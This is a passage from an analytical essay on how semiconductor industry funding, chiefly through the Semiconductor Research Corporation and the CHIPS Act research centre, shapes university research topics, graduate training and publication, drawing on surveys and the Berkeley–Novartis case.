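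Khan's interviews were better balanced. The dissertation names 47 interviewees, of whom 17 were university researchers or led university centres. But all 17 had taken part in programmes that SRC ran or helped to fund, and Khan found the academics with NRI money "coy" about the demands that came with it. Neither study would include a professor whose question fitted nothing on the list and who gave up on SRC.

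The defence also depends on SRC's money having added researchers as well as dollars. A professor's hours are limited, so if she takes on a silicon project she may drop slower work. If the money instead let her department hire a colleague, the slower work need not be lost. To find out which happened more often, someone would have to compare professors who won SRC contracts with similar professors who narrowly missed out, following both groups for years rather than just interviewing the winners.

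The defence is weaker still for the 2000s, because SRC's members began to influence public research money too. Under a 2004 agreement, industry researchers chosen by SRC reviewed proposals to a National Science Foundation programme on nanoelectronics. In 2010 the federal government announced its own nanoelectronics initiative, whose first listed aim matched the NRI's. After 2012 most of DARPA's money for alternatives to conventional silicon went through an SRC programme. These changes left professors who disagreed with the industry's view of the future with fewer other places to apply for funding.

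In this case the firms were steering public money towards distant research, so the charge of short-termism doesn't apply. The danger was that the successor to the silicon transistor might lie outside the directions the firms had chosen, where fewer people would be looking for it.

### Who should set a national agenda?

The same argument came up again, with far more money at stake, after Congress passed the CHIPS Act in 2022. The act provided $11 billion for chip research. Congress also required the Department of Commerce to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC), a consortium of public bodies and private companies. Commerce chose a new non-profit, Natcast, to run it. Congress did not specify how far the center should follow the industry's existing plans.

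*How to Make the NSTC a Moonshot Success* (2024), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, urged the National Semiconductor Technology Center (NSTC) to take on hard, long-term problems that no company had enough reason to solve alone. IFP contrasted this approach with the Decadal Plan, from which SRC now draws its research needs. It thought that three of the plan's five main topics largely matched what established chipmakers were already doing.

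IFP's best examples concern new materials. Trying an unfamiliar material may contaminate a production line worth billions of dollars, so manufacturers prefer to let someone else go first, which leaves start-ups with nowhere to prove that their materials work. Imec, a research centre in Belgium, had brought companies together for fifteen years to develop transistors made of gallium nitride on silicon. In 2023 its devices outperformed the industry's alternatives. IFP wanted the American centre to support similarly long-term work, with one main campus and enough public money in its first five years to resist capture by industry.

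IFP also accused chipmakers of being slow to replace the PFAS chemicals in their factories. This was a little unfair to SRC, which was inviting university proposals on PFAS that same spring. But IFP was asking for a place to test new chemicals on factory equipment, and a few university projects are no substitute for that.

The case for following industry more closely is that research is of little use if nobody can manufacture the result. In 2003, an SRC task force complained that government nanotechnology research lacked direction and was of limited immediate value to chipmakers. In 2011, Welser urged federal agencies to involve companies early so that ideas would reach people who could apply them. IFP accepted part of this argument. It wanted start-ups at the center to work with production-style tools, because designs that succeed on perfect laboratory equipment often fail in a factory.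 It also expected the center to depend more on companies' fees after its first five years.

Both sides therefore wanted industry engineers involved, but disagreed about who should have the final say. IFP based its proposals on dozens of interviews with chip start-up founders and venture capitalists, many of whom could have gained from a center that invested in young companies. Large manufacturers have an equally obvious interest in research that suits their existing factories. The NRI's history supports IFP on long-term problems, since the firms took years to act and then relied on public money. It also supports the manufacturers on one point, because academics working on the NRI's devices needed industry's help to see what a usable switch would have to do.

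Natcast had little chance to try either approach. In August 2025 the Department of Commerce's *Natcast CEO Letter* (2025) declared Natcast's agreement void, on the grounds that the previous administration had established Natcast in violation of federal law. The department announced that the National Institute of Standards and Technology would take over the center. Natcast, which had signed up 200 companies and academic institutions as members, dismissed its staff and closed that September.

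The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Semiconductors* (2026) that Commerce had cancelled Natcast's $7.4 billion award and lost $64.1 million in closing costs. In April 2026 Commerce issued a new charter under which it would run the center itself. A month later its officials had not discussed the center with the Department of Defense, the Department of Energy or the National Science Foundation, although the law gives all three a role. GAO recommended a detailed plan and timetable, and Commerce agreed.

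Commerce has meanwhile offered chip research money directly to individual companies. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent worth up to $874 million with seven firms, according to Jamison's *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (2026). Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes awards to four more in October, for work on power semiconductors. In November Commerce finalized an award of up to $38 million to one company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

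Some of this research is far from routine, including work on quantum computing, for which GAO counted about $2 billion in preliminary awards. But the companies are pursuing separate projects, often giving the government equity in exchange for funding. This arrangement differs greatly from both the shared industry agenda that IFP opposed and the independent public agenda it wanted.

The National Science Foundation has given manufacturers a more direct say in a programme it launched in September 2026 to bring chip materials only a few atoms thick from the laboratory to the factory. According to Executive Gov's *NSF Program Targets Low-Dimensional Chip Tech Scale-Up*, industry partners will review each team's results at every phase, so that the technologies that advance are ones manufacturers are prepared to adopt.

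## What did the firms' priorities do to graduate training?

The firms' priorities helped determine what SRC's students worked on and which employers they met. There is little evidence that industry money made students feel less free or changed the careers they wanted, though most of the evidence on this question comes from other industry-backed programmes rather than from SRC's students.

SRC's members were paying for graduate students they might later hire, as well as for research. Only one company at a time can employ the person who spent four years on a problem, even though any company can read the resulting paper. The National Science Foundation's *Cooperative Industry/Government Semiconductor Research*, which describes one of the agency's grants to SRC, distinguishes between the research findings that universities pass to industry and the knowledge that graduate students take with them.

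SRC helps companies recruit its students. Its *How-Tos for Industry* includes instructions for finding them on LinkedIn. In *Stay Engaged*, SRC tells students that member firms can keep recruiting them for up to two years after they leave the programme. SRC also advises companies to watch the research talks at its online careers event to "identify emerging talent".

Firms in similar programmes value access to students highly. In the 1990s, Ailes, Roessner and Feller surveyed 355 company representatives at the National Science Foundation's Engineering Research Centers. Those whose companies had hired students rated access to them above every other benefit of membership. Schneider (2007) reviews the survey in *A Multivariate Study of Graduate Student Satisfaction and Other Outcomes*, a master's thesis at North Carolina State University.

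### How many students, and where they went

SRC supported 202 graduate students in May 1984. By its 25th anniversary in 2007 the total had passed 5,500, according to a speech by the head of the chipmakers' trade body, quoted in Chip History's *SRC 25th Anniversary*. In 2011 Welser told Congress that SRC had supported nearly 9,000 students since its founding and was supporting 1,500 a year. GrantForward's more recent figure of more than 1,200 suggests that the programme has not grown since.

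SRC's *Semiconductor Research Corp. Awards Scholarships and Fellowship to 28 Students* (2001) gives the best hiring figure. Over 15 years, about 70 per cent of the students on SRC's fellowships and scholarships had taken full-time jobs with member companies, and another 10 per cent had joined university faculties.

This group was small and unusual. SRC expected to support 68 fellows and scholars that autumn, paying their tuition and living costs and finding them mentors and internships. It chose fellows partly for how relevant their proposed research was to its goals, according to WPI's *Semiconductor Research Corporation Graduate Fellowship Program*. The 70 per cent figure may therefore be too high for the thousands of students SRC paid through their professors' contracts. Georgia Tech reported that many of its 95 SRC-funded graduate students went on to member firms, but did not say how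 many.

The figure also does not measure how many students SRC steered towards its members. These companies included many of the largest employers of chip engineers, and students who applied for a chip fellowship probably already wanted that kind of work.

The 10 per cent who joined faculties may seem low, given the founders' fear that industry was using up the supply of professors. About a third of graduates from another federal programme, the Science and Technology Centers, were working in academia when researchers surveyed them in the 1990s. The comparison is rough because those centres also covered other sciences.

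The firms' priorities could have affected training in four ways:

- the needs list could supply the thesis topic;
- SRC could stop paying for a project before the student finished her degree;
- company engineers could draw students towards particular careers;
- money for listed topics could attract students away from other specialties.

### Who chose the thesis topic?

By the time a student joins an SRC contract, her professor has already matched the project to a listed research need and promised SRC yearly deliverables. She may have plenty of freedom in how she solves the problem but much less in choosing it.

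In *Unintended consequences of cooperative research* (2001), Behrens and Gray tested whether industry-funded students were worse off than others. They surveyed graduate students in chemical and electrical engineering at six universities, two with high industry funding, two with medium and two with low. Industry sponsored 45 per cent of the students, government sponsored 34 per cent, and 21 per cent had no outside sponsor. The questions covered the students' research, dealings with advisers, publications and career plans.

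Schneider reports that for 85 per cent of the students, the research project was also the thesis. Only 44 per cent had chosen their own topic, and about a fifth said someone had assigned it to them. But students with industry money felt no more constrained than the others and were just as likely to be doing basic research. They generally thought they had more influence over their work than anyone else did.

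Students funded by their university reported less influence from their funder than students with industry or government sponsors. On this measure, having an outside sponsor mattered more than whether the sponsor was a company. This supports SRC's defenders, since a student who avoids the firms' list by joining a federal project may have to follow an agency's priorities instead.

The survey has weaknesses. Only 43 per cent of students replied. Schneider gives the sample as 824, but the test of funders' influence included only about 400 students. Gray knew the subject well but was not a complete outsider. He also directed the evaluation of a federal programme of industry-university centres, and some of the industry-sponsored students worked in centres of that kind.

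*The traffic in students*, by Slaughter, Campbell and colleagues (2002), gives a less positive account. They interviewed 37 science and engineering professors who worked with companies, and used the phrase "tokens of exchange" for graduate students in their subtitle. They drew on anthropological theories of ritual exchange, which explain how gifts create lasting ties between groups. On this view, a professor who sends a good student to a company may also be maintaining a relationship that could bring in the next contract.

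The professors were particularly worried about how company work affected their students. They had to decide which projects were suitable for training, and they revised their criteria as they went along. The main difficulties concerned intellectual property. Professors negotiated with companies over limits on what students could publish, who would own students' inventions and how far students should get involved in start-ups.

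The two studies disagree about whether industry money causes students special problems, and their methods explain much of the disagreement. Behrens and Gray asked students how free they felt, while Slaughter and her colleagues asked professors about negotiations that students might never see. If a professor persuades a company to drop a limit on publication, she may remember a conflict while her student reports no constraint, and both can be accurate.

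Slaughter and her colleagues interviewed only professors with industry ties, so they could not tell whether professors with government money had as many worries. Behrens and Gray could compare industry funding with government funding, but asking students how free they feel is a poor way to detect whether firms narrowed the research agenda, especially if the firms had narrowed the choice of topics before the students arrived.

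The type of industry money matters too. Behrens and Gray grouped consortia with single companies, and Slaughter and her colleagues wrote about corporate projects in general. SRC's terms should prevent some of the disputes the professors described, because universities own the patents and researchers can publish. But in *SRC Guidance to Faculty Considering Applying for SRC Funding* (2023), MIT warned its professors about new contract terms, especially if they or their students had "entrepreneurial interests". SRC members' free licence could be a particular problem for a student who wants to build a company on her invention.

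### Yearly contracts and long doctorates

An engineering doctorate commonly takes about five years, but an SRC project usually lasts three, provided it passes every annual review. The funding may therefore run out before the student finishes. The professor must then win another contract, find a different sponsor or move the student to a new topic.

In the 1980s MIT's vice-president for research listed the issues that any agreement with industry had to settle. One, OTA reported, was how to fit the "multiyear efforts of graduate students" into the market's shorter timetable. Cornell's students found that a change of direction can be as disruptive as a cancelled contract when SRC redirected their group's research in 1999.

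Schneider describes a survey of 1,727 engineering professors by Strickland, Kannankutty and Morgan. Professors with high federal support supervised an average of 3.1 doctoral students and 2.1 master's students, while those with high industry support supervised 2.1 and 2.8. Doctoral students therefore made up about 60 per cent of the students in the federal group and 43 per cent in the industry group. These figures fit the researchers' concern that short industry projects might suit master's students and offer less to doctoral students.

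The survey doesn't prove that short contracts caused the difference. Professors who prefer applied work may attract both company money and students who want a quick route into industry, and a master's degree may serve those students well. If professors avoided taking on doctoral students because they couldn't promise them funding, that would be a greater problem for SRC, which wanted to strengthen university research.

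SRC's fellowships partly protect students from the uncertainty of yearly renewal, because they support a student rather than a project. Rutgers' *Graduate Fellowship Program* describes funding for up to five years, long enough for most doctorates. In 2001, however, the limit was three years, and the programme had only 68 fellows and scholars that autumn, so it could protect few students.

### Liaisons and careers

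In *SRC Liaison Program*, SRC describes its industry liaisons as mentors to students "preparing to enter the semiconductor industry", which implies that the students have already chosen a career. Welser made a more modest claim for the mentors in the NRI, saying that they improved students' education, showed them possible careers and helped them to be productive once they graduated.

Surveys have found little sign that industry sponsors change students' plans. In Behrens and Gray's survey, about 67 per cent of students wanted to work in industry and 29 per cent in academia, with no difference between sponsors. Gluck, Blumenthal and Stoto surveyed 693 students and postdoctoral fellows at six research universities in the 1980s. They found no significant difference in career paths, according to Schneider, although they had expected one.

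But students and fellows with direct industry support reported fewer publications, an average of 2.62 compared with 3.91 for the others. They were also more likely to report a patent or patent application, by 12.1 per cent to 3.7 per cent. Companies may value a patent on an applicant's record, but university hiring committees will usually care more about papers. Students may therefore keep their academic ambitions while becoming less competitive for academic jobs. The survey asked about industry ties in biotechnology, where patents and publishing habits differ from those in chip research, so the gap may not be the same for SRC's students.

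Liaisons may influence which company a student joins more than whether she goes into industry. A consortium gives her choice of employer some protection, because many rival firms want to hire her. Programmes run for one company protect that choice less. In February 2026, Intel (2026) invited universities in Ohio, Oregon, Arizona and New Mexico to apply for a scholarship and fellowship programme that SRC manages. Its stated purpose was to build a "pipeline" of skilled people in regions where Intel has large operations. Matthews (2020), in *The Benefits (and Limitations) of Semiconductor-University Collaborations*, raised a related worry that students who train on one company's equipment may learn too little about other companies' equipment.

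Contact with industry also has benefits. In the survey by Strickland and his co-authors, 61 per cent of professors with industry support said that research gave students a better understanding of real-world problems, compared with 33 per cent of those with federal support. Federally supported professors were more likely to say that students gained experience across disciplines (50 per cent to 37 per cent). The two groups differed little on fundamental research skills, which 93 per cent of federally supported professors and 88 per cent of industry-supported professors thought their students acquired.

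Graduates of industry-university centres were also positive about their training. Scott, Schaad and Brock compared 98 of them with 70 graduates of similar programmes at the same universities. The centre graduates gave higher ratings on 14 of 17 questions, including those on communication, teamwork and contact with researchers. Schneider warns that the centres may have recruited more able students and that the two groups had different levels of financial support. The centre graduates suggested more access to faculty as an improvement.

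Employers' praise is harder to interpret. In the survey by Ailes and colleagues, 80 per cent of company representatives who had hired from the Engineering Research Centers rated those recruits as better prepared for industry than their peers. But another researcher who interviewed the graduates' supervisors had to end 38 per cent of the interviews because the supervisors did not know which of their employees had trained at the centres.

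The kind of contact students have with a company probably matters as well. In a case published by the National Academies, a chemistry student who solved a problem for a company said the most important thing she learned was how to communicate. She also learned to talk directly to the company's laboratory chemist, rather than through a liaison, if she could.

### The specialties that students might have chosen

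OTA worried in 1985 that exciting new ventures with industry would recruit students from other areas and upset the balance among university programmes. Attracting students to semiconductors was one of SRC's founding objectives. Whether this took students from other fields depends on what they would have done otherwise. Some might have studied a different branch of engineering, while others might have skipped graduate school to work for a company.

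SRC was large enough in its field to influence that choice. According to a federal grant description on Grantome, written when SRC had committed more than $150 million, SRC supported over half of all generic research on silicon. A student who wanted to study silicon would have had trouble avoiding SRC's priorities, and an undecided student would have found more paid places on SRC's topics than on many others.

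Suppose one professor in a department has an SRC contract that pays for two students, while her colleague studies how chips age over a hundred years and has no money for students. Two new students choose the funded projects. Neither feels any pressure, and both may get an excellent education. But if this happens every year, the second professor will retire without having trained anyone to continue her work. Such a shift could outlast the contracts that caused it, because today's doctoral students later supervise the next generation.

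The surveys by Behrens and Gray and by Gluck and his co-authors could not detect such a shift because they questioned students who had already chosen a field. SRC's hiring record covers where its fellows and scholars went to work, not what they went on to study. To measure the effect on specialties, researchers would need to compare the number of doctorates over time in fields with and without SRC money.

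They would also need to follow the graduates. A student who learns to model cracks in solder may spend her career on solder or use the same methods on aircraft and bridges, and none of these studies followed students long enough to find out which was more common.

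## Does industry money change what academics study and publish?

Industry money seems to change what academics study and publish, but the size of the change varies, and firms often fund people who were already doing the work they want. Few researchers have measured SRC's own effect on professors, so most of the evidence comes from medicine, biology and food. Companies in those fields often pay for studies of products they already sell. A consortium for precompetitive research has less reason to do that, so some of the worst findings may not apply to chips.

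Independence has four parts, and a sponsor can restrict one while leaving the others alone. A toolmaker that pays a professor to test its new machine could interfere with her in any of these:

- choosing the question, if it will pay her to test the machine but not to ask whether factories need it;
- choosing the method, if it tells her to compare the machine with a ten-year-old model instead of a rival's latest one;
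- publishing on time, if it asks her to wait while it applies for a patent;
- publishing a result that harms the funder, if it tries to stop her reporting that the machine cracks wafers.

SRC openly limits the choice of research questions through its list of needs, and its 60-day rule on drafts affects the timing of publication. Its effect on the other two is harder to see from its documents.

### Did the money change the professor, or did the firm pick her?

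If a survey finds that professors with company money do more applied research than professors without it, the money may have drawn them towards applied work. Or companies, which want practical results, may have chosen professors who would have done applied work anyway. Suppose a department has four engineers who spend 80 per cent of their time on applied problems and six physicists who spend 20 per cent. If a company funds only the engineers, the survey will find a gap of 60 percentage points even though the money changed nobody's research.

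Selection and influence can also occur in the same project. *Cooperative Science* (Johnson, Tornatzky and Schlaaff, 1984) describes nine projects in which a university scientist and a company scientist worked together with National Science Foundation money. In six of them the professor had already consulted for the company, so the partners had mostly chosen people they knew. Yet participants in two-thirds of the projects said the collaboration had changed their methods or topics. They generally welcomed the change, and almost all were enthusiastic by the end. They may have overstated their enthusiasm, because the foundation's own staff interviewed them while several teams were applying to renew their grants.

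A single survey can't separate selection from influence. Following the same professors before and after they take company money is better, although a professor may seek company money because her interests have already changed. Comparing professors who narrowly won a contract with those who narrowly lost is better still, since the two groups should be similar. Researchers can also look for an outside event, such as a budget cut, that changes people's funding regardless of what they work on.

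Without such a comparison, the same facts support opposite conclusions. Aitken, Abdalla and colleagues made this point about AI language research in *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023). They thought it extremely difficult to tell corporate capture from collaboration that benefits both sides.

### Choosing the question

Some of the evidence on research topics favours industry. *Industry funding and university professors' research performance* (Gulbrandsen and Smeby, 2005) reports a survey of nearly 2,000 tenured professors at Norwegian universities. Those with industry money described their research as more applied, but they published more than their colleagues. According to Aitken and colleagues, the study also found that company funding let professors examine more novel and interesting topics. However, this was a single survey, and Norwegian firms may have picked the most energetic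 professors.

In *Industry Induces Academic Science to Know Less about More* (2010), the sociologist James Evans studied academic research on *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed that plant biologists use as a standard laboratory plant, and the companies that supported this research. He combined fieldwork with statistical models that followed the research over time. According to AcaWiki's *Industry collaboration and theory in academic science*, he argued that academics have good career reasons to work within a theory and refine it, whereas companies are fairly indifferent to theory. A seed company will be happy with a gene that helps crops survive drought, even if nobody can explain how it works. Evans argued that this indifference pushes academics towards exploration and speculation, so they spread their work over more topics and understand each one less well.

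This is almost the opposite of agenda narrowing. Evans's design is stronger than a single survey, but he could not control which academics the companies chose. Unlike SRC's members, his companies also had no common list of needs. Firms that agree on a list can concentrate a field's effort, as SRC's members did when they kept university research on silicon. Firms without one may scatter that effort by each following their own interests.

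Health research gives more support to the critics. *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) found 36 studies of corporate influence on research topics in three databases, covering industries including medicine, tobacco, food and biotechnology. Nineteen compared the topics of research with different sponsors and showed that industry tends to favour products, processes and activities that can be sold. Lisa Bero, a co-author, later told a workshop that the sponsored agendas rarely matched public health needs, according to the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023).

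Fabbri also led a study of projects sponsored by food companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that 40 per cent of these projects looked at lack of exercise as a cause of ill health and only 10 per cent looked at highly processed food. Each project may have been sound, since exercise does affect health, but a government that relied on this research would learn much more about exercise than about the sponsors' products.

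The 19 comparisons don't rule out the possibility that the companies chose scientists who already studied exercise. That possibility matters a great deal when judging whether a particular professor was independent, but less when judging a whole field. If a company doubles the number of projects on exercise, the balance of evidence shifts even if no scientist has changed her interests.

Many academics say that commercial prospects affect what they study. In 1996 David Blumenthal, a health policy researcher, and his colleagues published a survey of more than 2,000 life scientists at 50 American universities. Among those with industry funding, 35 per cent said that the chance of a commercial application had influenced their choice of topics, compared with 14 per cent of those without it. This gap may understate industry's influence. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* points out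 that researchers may be unaware of outside influences on their agenda, and that industry can affect scientists who have no direct company ties. A student on a federal grant, for example, may choose her topic after reading journals full of company-funded papers.

### What happened when federal money disappeared

*Cutting the Innovation Engine* (Babina, He and colleagues, 2023) addresses the problem of selection by studying sudden cuts in federal funding. It links grant records from 22 American universities between 2001 and 2017 to patents, biomedical publications, tax records and career histories.

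The study looked for narrow fields in which federal funding fell by at least 40 per cent in one year and later recovered. Such a temporary drop is more likely to come from budget politics than from a field running out of good ideas. It also affects everyone who relies on that field's money, whether they prefer basic or applied work. The study found 61 funding programmes with such a cut, and compared about 1,300 people who had received most of their money from those programmes with about 16,700 whose programmes had escaped large cuts.

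The two groups had been similar before the cuts. Afterwards, the affected researchers' total funding fell by 14 per cent. Their federal funding fell by more, but private funders made up part of the difference: in fields that received any private money, it rose by 29 per cent. The researchers' output changed too:

| Output | Change after the cut | Kind of work affected |
|---|---|---|
| Publications | Fell by about 15% | The lost papers tended to be more basic and more often cited |
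| Chance of being an inventor on a patent | Roughly doubled | The extra patents tended to be less cited and useful in fewer fields |
| Chance of founding a high-tech start-up | Fell by about 80% of the average | Graduate students and postdoctoral researchers lost most |

If the federal cuts had only left researchers with less money, researchers should have produced less of everything, including patents. Babina and colleagues therefore concluded that the source of the money probably mattered as well as the amount. Federal grants usually leave researchers free to use their results, while companies claim rights to them by contract. Of the patents that went to private firms, more than 40 per cent went to the company that had funded the research, compared with the 1.6 per cent expected by chance.

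These effects are proportionally large, but patents and start-ups were rare to begin with. In an average year, 0.23 per cent of the people in the study were inventors on a patent. The study's private funders included non-profit bodies as well as companies, and its publication data covered only biomedicine. Most importantly, these researchers lost federal money as they gained private money, so the study is good evidence of what happens when private funding replaces public funding, but weaker evidence of what happens when a company adds money to a healthy public budget.

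SRC's patent terms should prevent some of this shift towards company ownership. The loss of basic research papers is more relevant to chips. If Congress cut federal support for physics and engineering, more professors would depend on the firms' list of research needs.

### Choosing the method

A sponsor can influence a study's answer through its method without changing the research question. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a 2006 overview of clinical trials, in which most industry-funded trials compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, another of the sponsor's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. A placebo trial can properly test whether a drug works at all, but none of these comparisons would show that a competitor's drug works better.

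According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, money from drug, tobacco, food and chemical companies biases results towards the sponsor's product, even after researchers account for differences in method. Checking each study for technical faults will therefore not reveal all of this bias, which could come from how a sponsor frames the question, how scientists carry out the study, or what they leave out of the report.

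Selection offers an innocent explanation for some of this pattern too. A company with good reason to think its drug works will pay for more trials, and many will succeed. The pattern is also not always strong. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis by Rao that found 3.2 per cent more positive findings in industry-funded nutrition studies than in others.

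SRC's professors should face less of this pressure, since members do not pool their money to prove that one company's chip beats another's. But judging a new technology still means choosing what to measure. SRC's search for a new switch used measures, such as speed, that favoured devices able to do a transistor's job, so a slow device that could survive for a century in concrete would have looked like a failure.

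### Publishing on time

Companies have a legitimate reason to ask for a short delay in publication, because publishing an invention before applying for a patent can destroy the right to patent it. They may also want to keep results from competitors for longer. *Industry collaboration, scientific sharing, and the dissemination of knowledge* (2010), Evans's other paper on *Arabidopsis* research, examines the common claim that secrecy is the method companies use most often to profit from their discoveries.

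*Withholding Research Results in Academic Life Science* (Blumenthal et al., 1997) reports a survey of life scientists at the 50 universities that received the most money from the National Institutes of Health. It drew 2,167 replies, a response rate of 64 per cent. About a fifth of respondents had delayed publishing results by more than six months at least once in the previous three years. Their reasons included applying for patents, protecting their scientific lead and slowing the spread of unwelcome results.

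Scientists with industry ties were more likely to report a publication delay, but the link was stronger for scientists trying to commercialise their own research. A professor who hopes to start a company has much the same reason for secrecy as a corporate sponsor. Academics also keep secrets for non-financial reasons, such as beating another laboratory to a discovery, and banning company grants would not remove either motive.

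Industry funding may also affect how much professors publish. Among the German professors Hottenrott and Thorwarth (2010) studied, those who drew a larger share of their budget from industry later published fewer and less influential papers, although their patents attracted more citations. Possible explanations include the time company projects take, contracts that forbid researchers to disclose results, and topics that interest other scientists less.

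The German and Norwegian studies measured different things, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. The Norwegian survey compared professors with and without industry money, while the German study looked at the share of a professor's budget that came from industry. Blumenthal's 1996 survey suggests how both could be right. Life scientists with some industry funding published more than those without it, but those who got over two-thirds of their funding from industry were less productive than those who depended on it less. Modest amounts of company money may go to busy and successful laboratories, while very large amounts may crowd out other work.

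Fudickar, Hottenrott and Lawson found similarly mixed results for academic consulting. After accounting for which kinds of academics choose to consult, they found no general drop in research output. However, academics who consulted more were more likely to stop publishing altogether. Studies that count the papers of active researchers could easily miss them.

### Publishing what harms the funder

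Suppression is harder to count than delay, because a paper that is never published leaves no public record. Most of what researchers know about it comes from leaks, lawsuits and individual complaints. *The Tobacco Industry's Role in the 16 Cities Study* explains that researchers can reconstruct how tobacco companies influenced research on second-hand smoke only because millions of pages of the industry's internal documents became public.

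Complaints by individual scientists are harder to assess. In a talk reported by the Open Society Foundations, Jennifer Washburn, a critic of commercial influence on universities, described the case of Tyrone Hayes. Hayes, a biologist at the University of California, Berkeley, found that a common herbicide caused deformities in frogs. In Washburn's account, his sponsor, the Swiss agricultural company Syngenta, tried to delay publication and put his work through a long internal review, and Hayes had to repeat the research with other funding to publish it promptly. This is a critic's version of a dispute, but Syngenta had an obvious motive to interfere because it was paying for a safety study of a product it sold.

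### Berkeley and Novartis

Syngenta also inherited a much larger agreement at Berkeley that paid for basic plant science. In November 1998 the Swiss company Novartis promised the university's Department of Plant and Microbial Biology $25 million over five years. Novartis later merged its agricultural business with another company's to form Syngenta.

Unlike SRC, Novartis did not give the professors a list of needs. According to Times Higher Education's *$25 million way to go*, the money was for unrestricted research, and a committee with three members from Berkeley and two from Novartis would allocate it. Professors who signed a confidentiality agreement could use the company's private databases of plant genes. The dean who negotiated the deal called this access "essential", according to UC Davis' *Do Funding Sources Shape Research, Stifle Communication?*

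In return, Novartis got the first right to negotiate licences on 30 to 40 per cent of the department's discoveries, the Los Angeles Times' *Spotlight* reported. These could include inventions that taxpayers had funded. The company could also delay a paper for 30 days while it looked for patentable results, and for up to 90 days if it found any, according to *Institutional and/versus commercial media coverage* (Rudy and Ten Eyck, 2006).

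The Novartis deal divided the campus. Many professors and students believed that the university had negotiated it in secret. Graduate students had particular reason to be angry, because the company could review their work before publication and nobody had consulted them. Even so, about three years into the deal, Kreeger's *University Bargains with Students' Rights* reported that many of them said the company had not interfered with or delayed their papers.

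Berkeley's Academic Senate, which represents the faculty, asked for an outside review of the agreement. Lawrence Busch, a sociologist at Michigan State University, led a team of ten researchers who spent more than two years on it. Rudy and Ten Eyck, who worked on the project, describe interviews with 85 people, including 45 professors and 16 administrators but only six graduate students. They concluded that the agreement had "very little impact" on the department or on biotechnology as a research area.

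According to Blumenstyk (2004), the review also found that the department's research funding rose during the agreement, but so did that of another Berkeley biology department and a plant biology department at Michigan State. This simple comparison undermined the claim that the deal had helped the department win more grants. Berkeley sought patents on 20 of the department's inventions, ten of which came at least partly from the company's money. Syngenta expressed interest in six and licensed none. Busch said that neither the worst fears nor the greatest hopes had come true.

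The finding on topics is reassuring but limited. Robert Spear, who helped lead the Academic Senate when the deal began, complained that the review did not look directly enough at whether professors had changed their priorities. They may also have had too little time to change them. Renee Sung, a professor in the department, told the Daily Bruin (2000) that she and her colleagues could not easily switch projects to suit a company within a couple of years. By 2002 they knew that Syngenta would not renew the agreement. Company money also made up only 27 per cent of the department's sponsored research budget.

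The deal may have done its most serious damage to Ignacio Chapela, a microbial ecologist who was one of its leading critics. He had also co-written a disputed paper that reported traces of genetically modified maize among traditional Mexican varieties. His department, his dean and 14 outside referees supported his application for tenure, according to CAUT's *Berkeley reverses tenure denial of outspoken university critic*, but the university turned him down in 2003. Busch's team took no position on whether Chapela deserved tenure, but had "little doubt" that the relationship with Novartis had played a part in the decision. The university later reversed the denial.

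The review identified a possible conflict of interest among Berkeley's administrators, who had a valuable agreement to defend. This conflict could arise without any pressure from Novartis, and a survey of the professors who received the money would have missed it.

Busch's team saw little reason to repeat the experiment, but Berkeley was soon considering another large agreement, this time with the oil company BP. According to Oil Watchdog (2007), a group critical of the oil industry, the faculty senate voted down an amendment in 2007 asking for the review's recommendations to be considered. The senate agreed instead to set up a committee of senate chairs.

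### Do rival firms protect academics better than one sponsor?

A pool of rival companies should protect academics better than a single sponsor would when a result harms only one company in the pool. If a professor with SRC money finds that one toolmaker's machine cracks wafers, the toolmaker may want her to keep quiet, but the chipmakers that buy such machines will want to know. SRC can also survive the departure of any one member, whereas Berkeley's department lost its sponsor when Syngenta decided not to renew.

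According to Rudy and Ten Eyck, Berkeley's staff newspaper argued that professors with contracts from competing companies had felt unable to discuss their work with one another, and that a single sponsor for the whole department would let them talk freely. This is a good argument against separate contracts, but SRC avoids the problem without a single sponsor, by sharing its results with every member.

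Neither the studies described here nor Behrens and Gray's survey of students directly compared a pool with a single sponsor. The case for the pool therefore rests mostly on the companies' incentives, which can also count against it.

Tobacco companies competed for smokers, but none had a reason to publicise the dangers of smoke, because all of them stood to lose if the public learned about them. According to *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest*, the industry spent decades funding research that supported its interests and suppressing research that did not. Drinks companies share a similar interest. *Alcohol industry involvement in science* lists concerns about their sponsorship of research funding bodies and about research by their trade organisations. Money that passes through a funding body may look more independent than a grant from a brewer.

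Pooled funding protects a professor's choice of research question even less. A professor turned down by one company can normally try its competitor. But if the competitors have agreed on a single list of research needs and put most of their university money behind it, she will meet the same list throughout the industry. SRC's members were rivals throughout the 1990s, but this did not help a professor who wanted to replace the silicon transistor.

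Chipmakers also share some interests that could lead them to resist unwelcome results. For example, they all use PFAS chemicals. Research on substitutes could help every member by making a future ban less costly. A study of whether PFAS had made factory workers ill would be a harder test of the professors' independence, because a damaging finding could expose every member to lawsuits.

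## When is it better to let the funder choose the question?

A funder should choose the question when the work is close to a usable result, the funder knows which line of work leads there, and the public would value the result about as much as the funder would. Early research usually goes better if scientists choose their own questions. One formal model explains this by comparing the gains from directing scientists with the drawbacks. Another shows how a funder can mislead a whole field without directing anyone.

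### The price of giving orders

*Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation* (Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein, 2008) treats research as a chain of stages, all of which must succeed before there is a product to sell. At each stage a scientist can do practical work, which may carry the project to the next stage, or other work that he may enjoy more but that doesn't advance the project. He learns which he prefers only after studying the previous stage's results.

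A company can order a scientist to pursue practical research, while a university lets scientists choose what to work on. Scientists value this freedom, so companies have to pay them more. Aghion and colleagues cite research by Scott Stern on new biology PhDs with several job offers, which found that jobs with more scientific freedom paid roughly 20 to 30 per cent less.

The comparison depends on five quantities:

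- V, the value of success at the current stage;
- p, the chance that practical work succeeds;
- R, the wage a scientist accepts if he can choose his own work;
- z, the extra pay that would make up for doing work he does not want to do;
- α, the chance that he prefers the practical line anyway.

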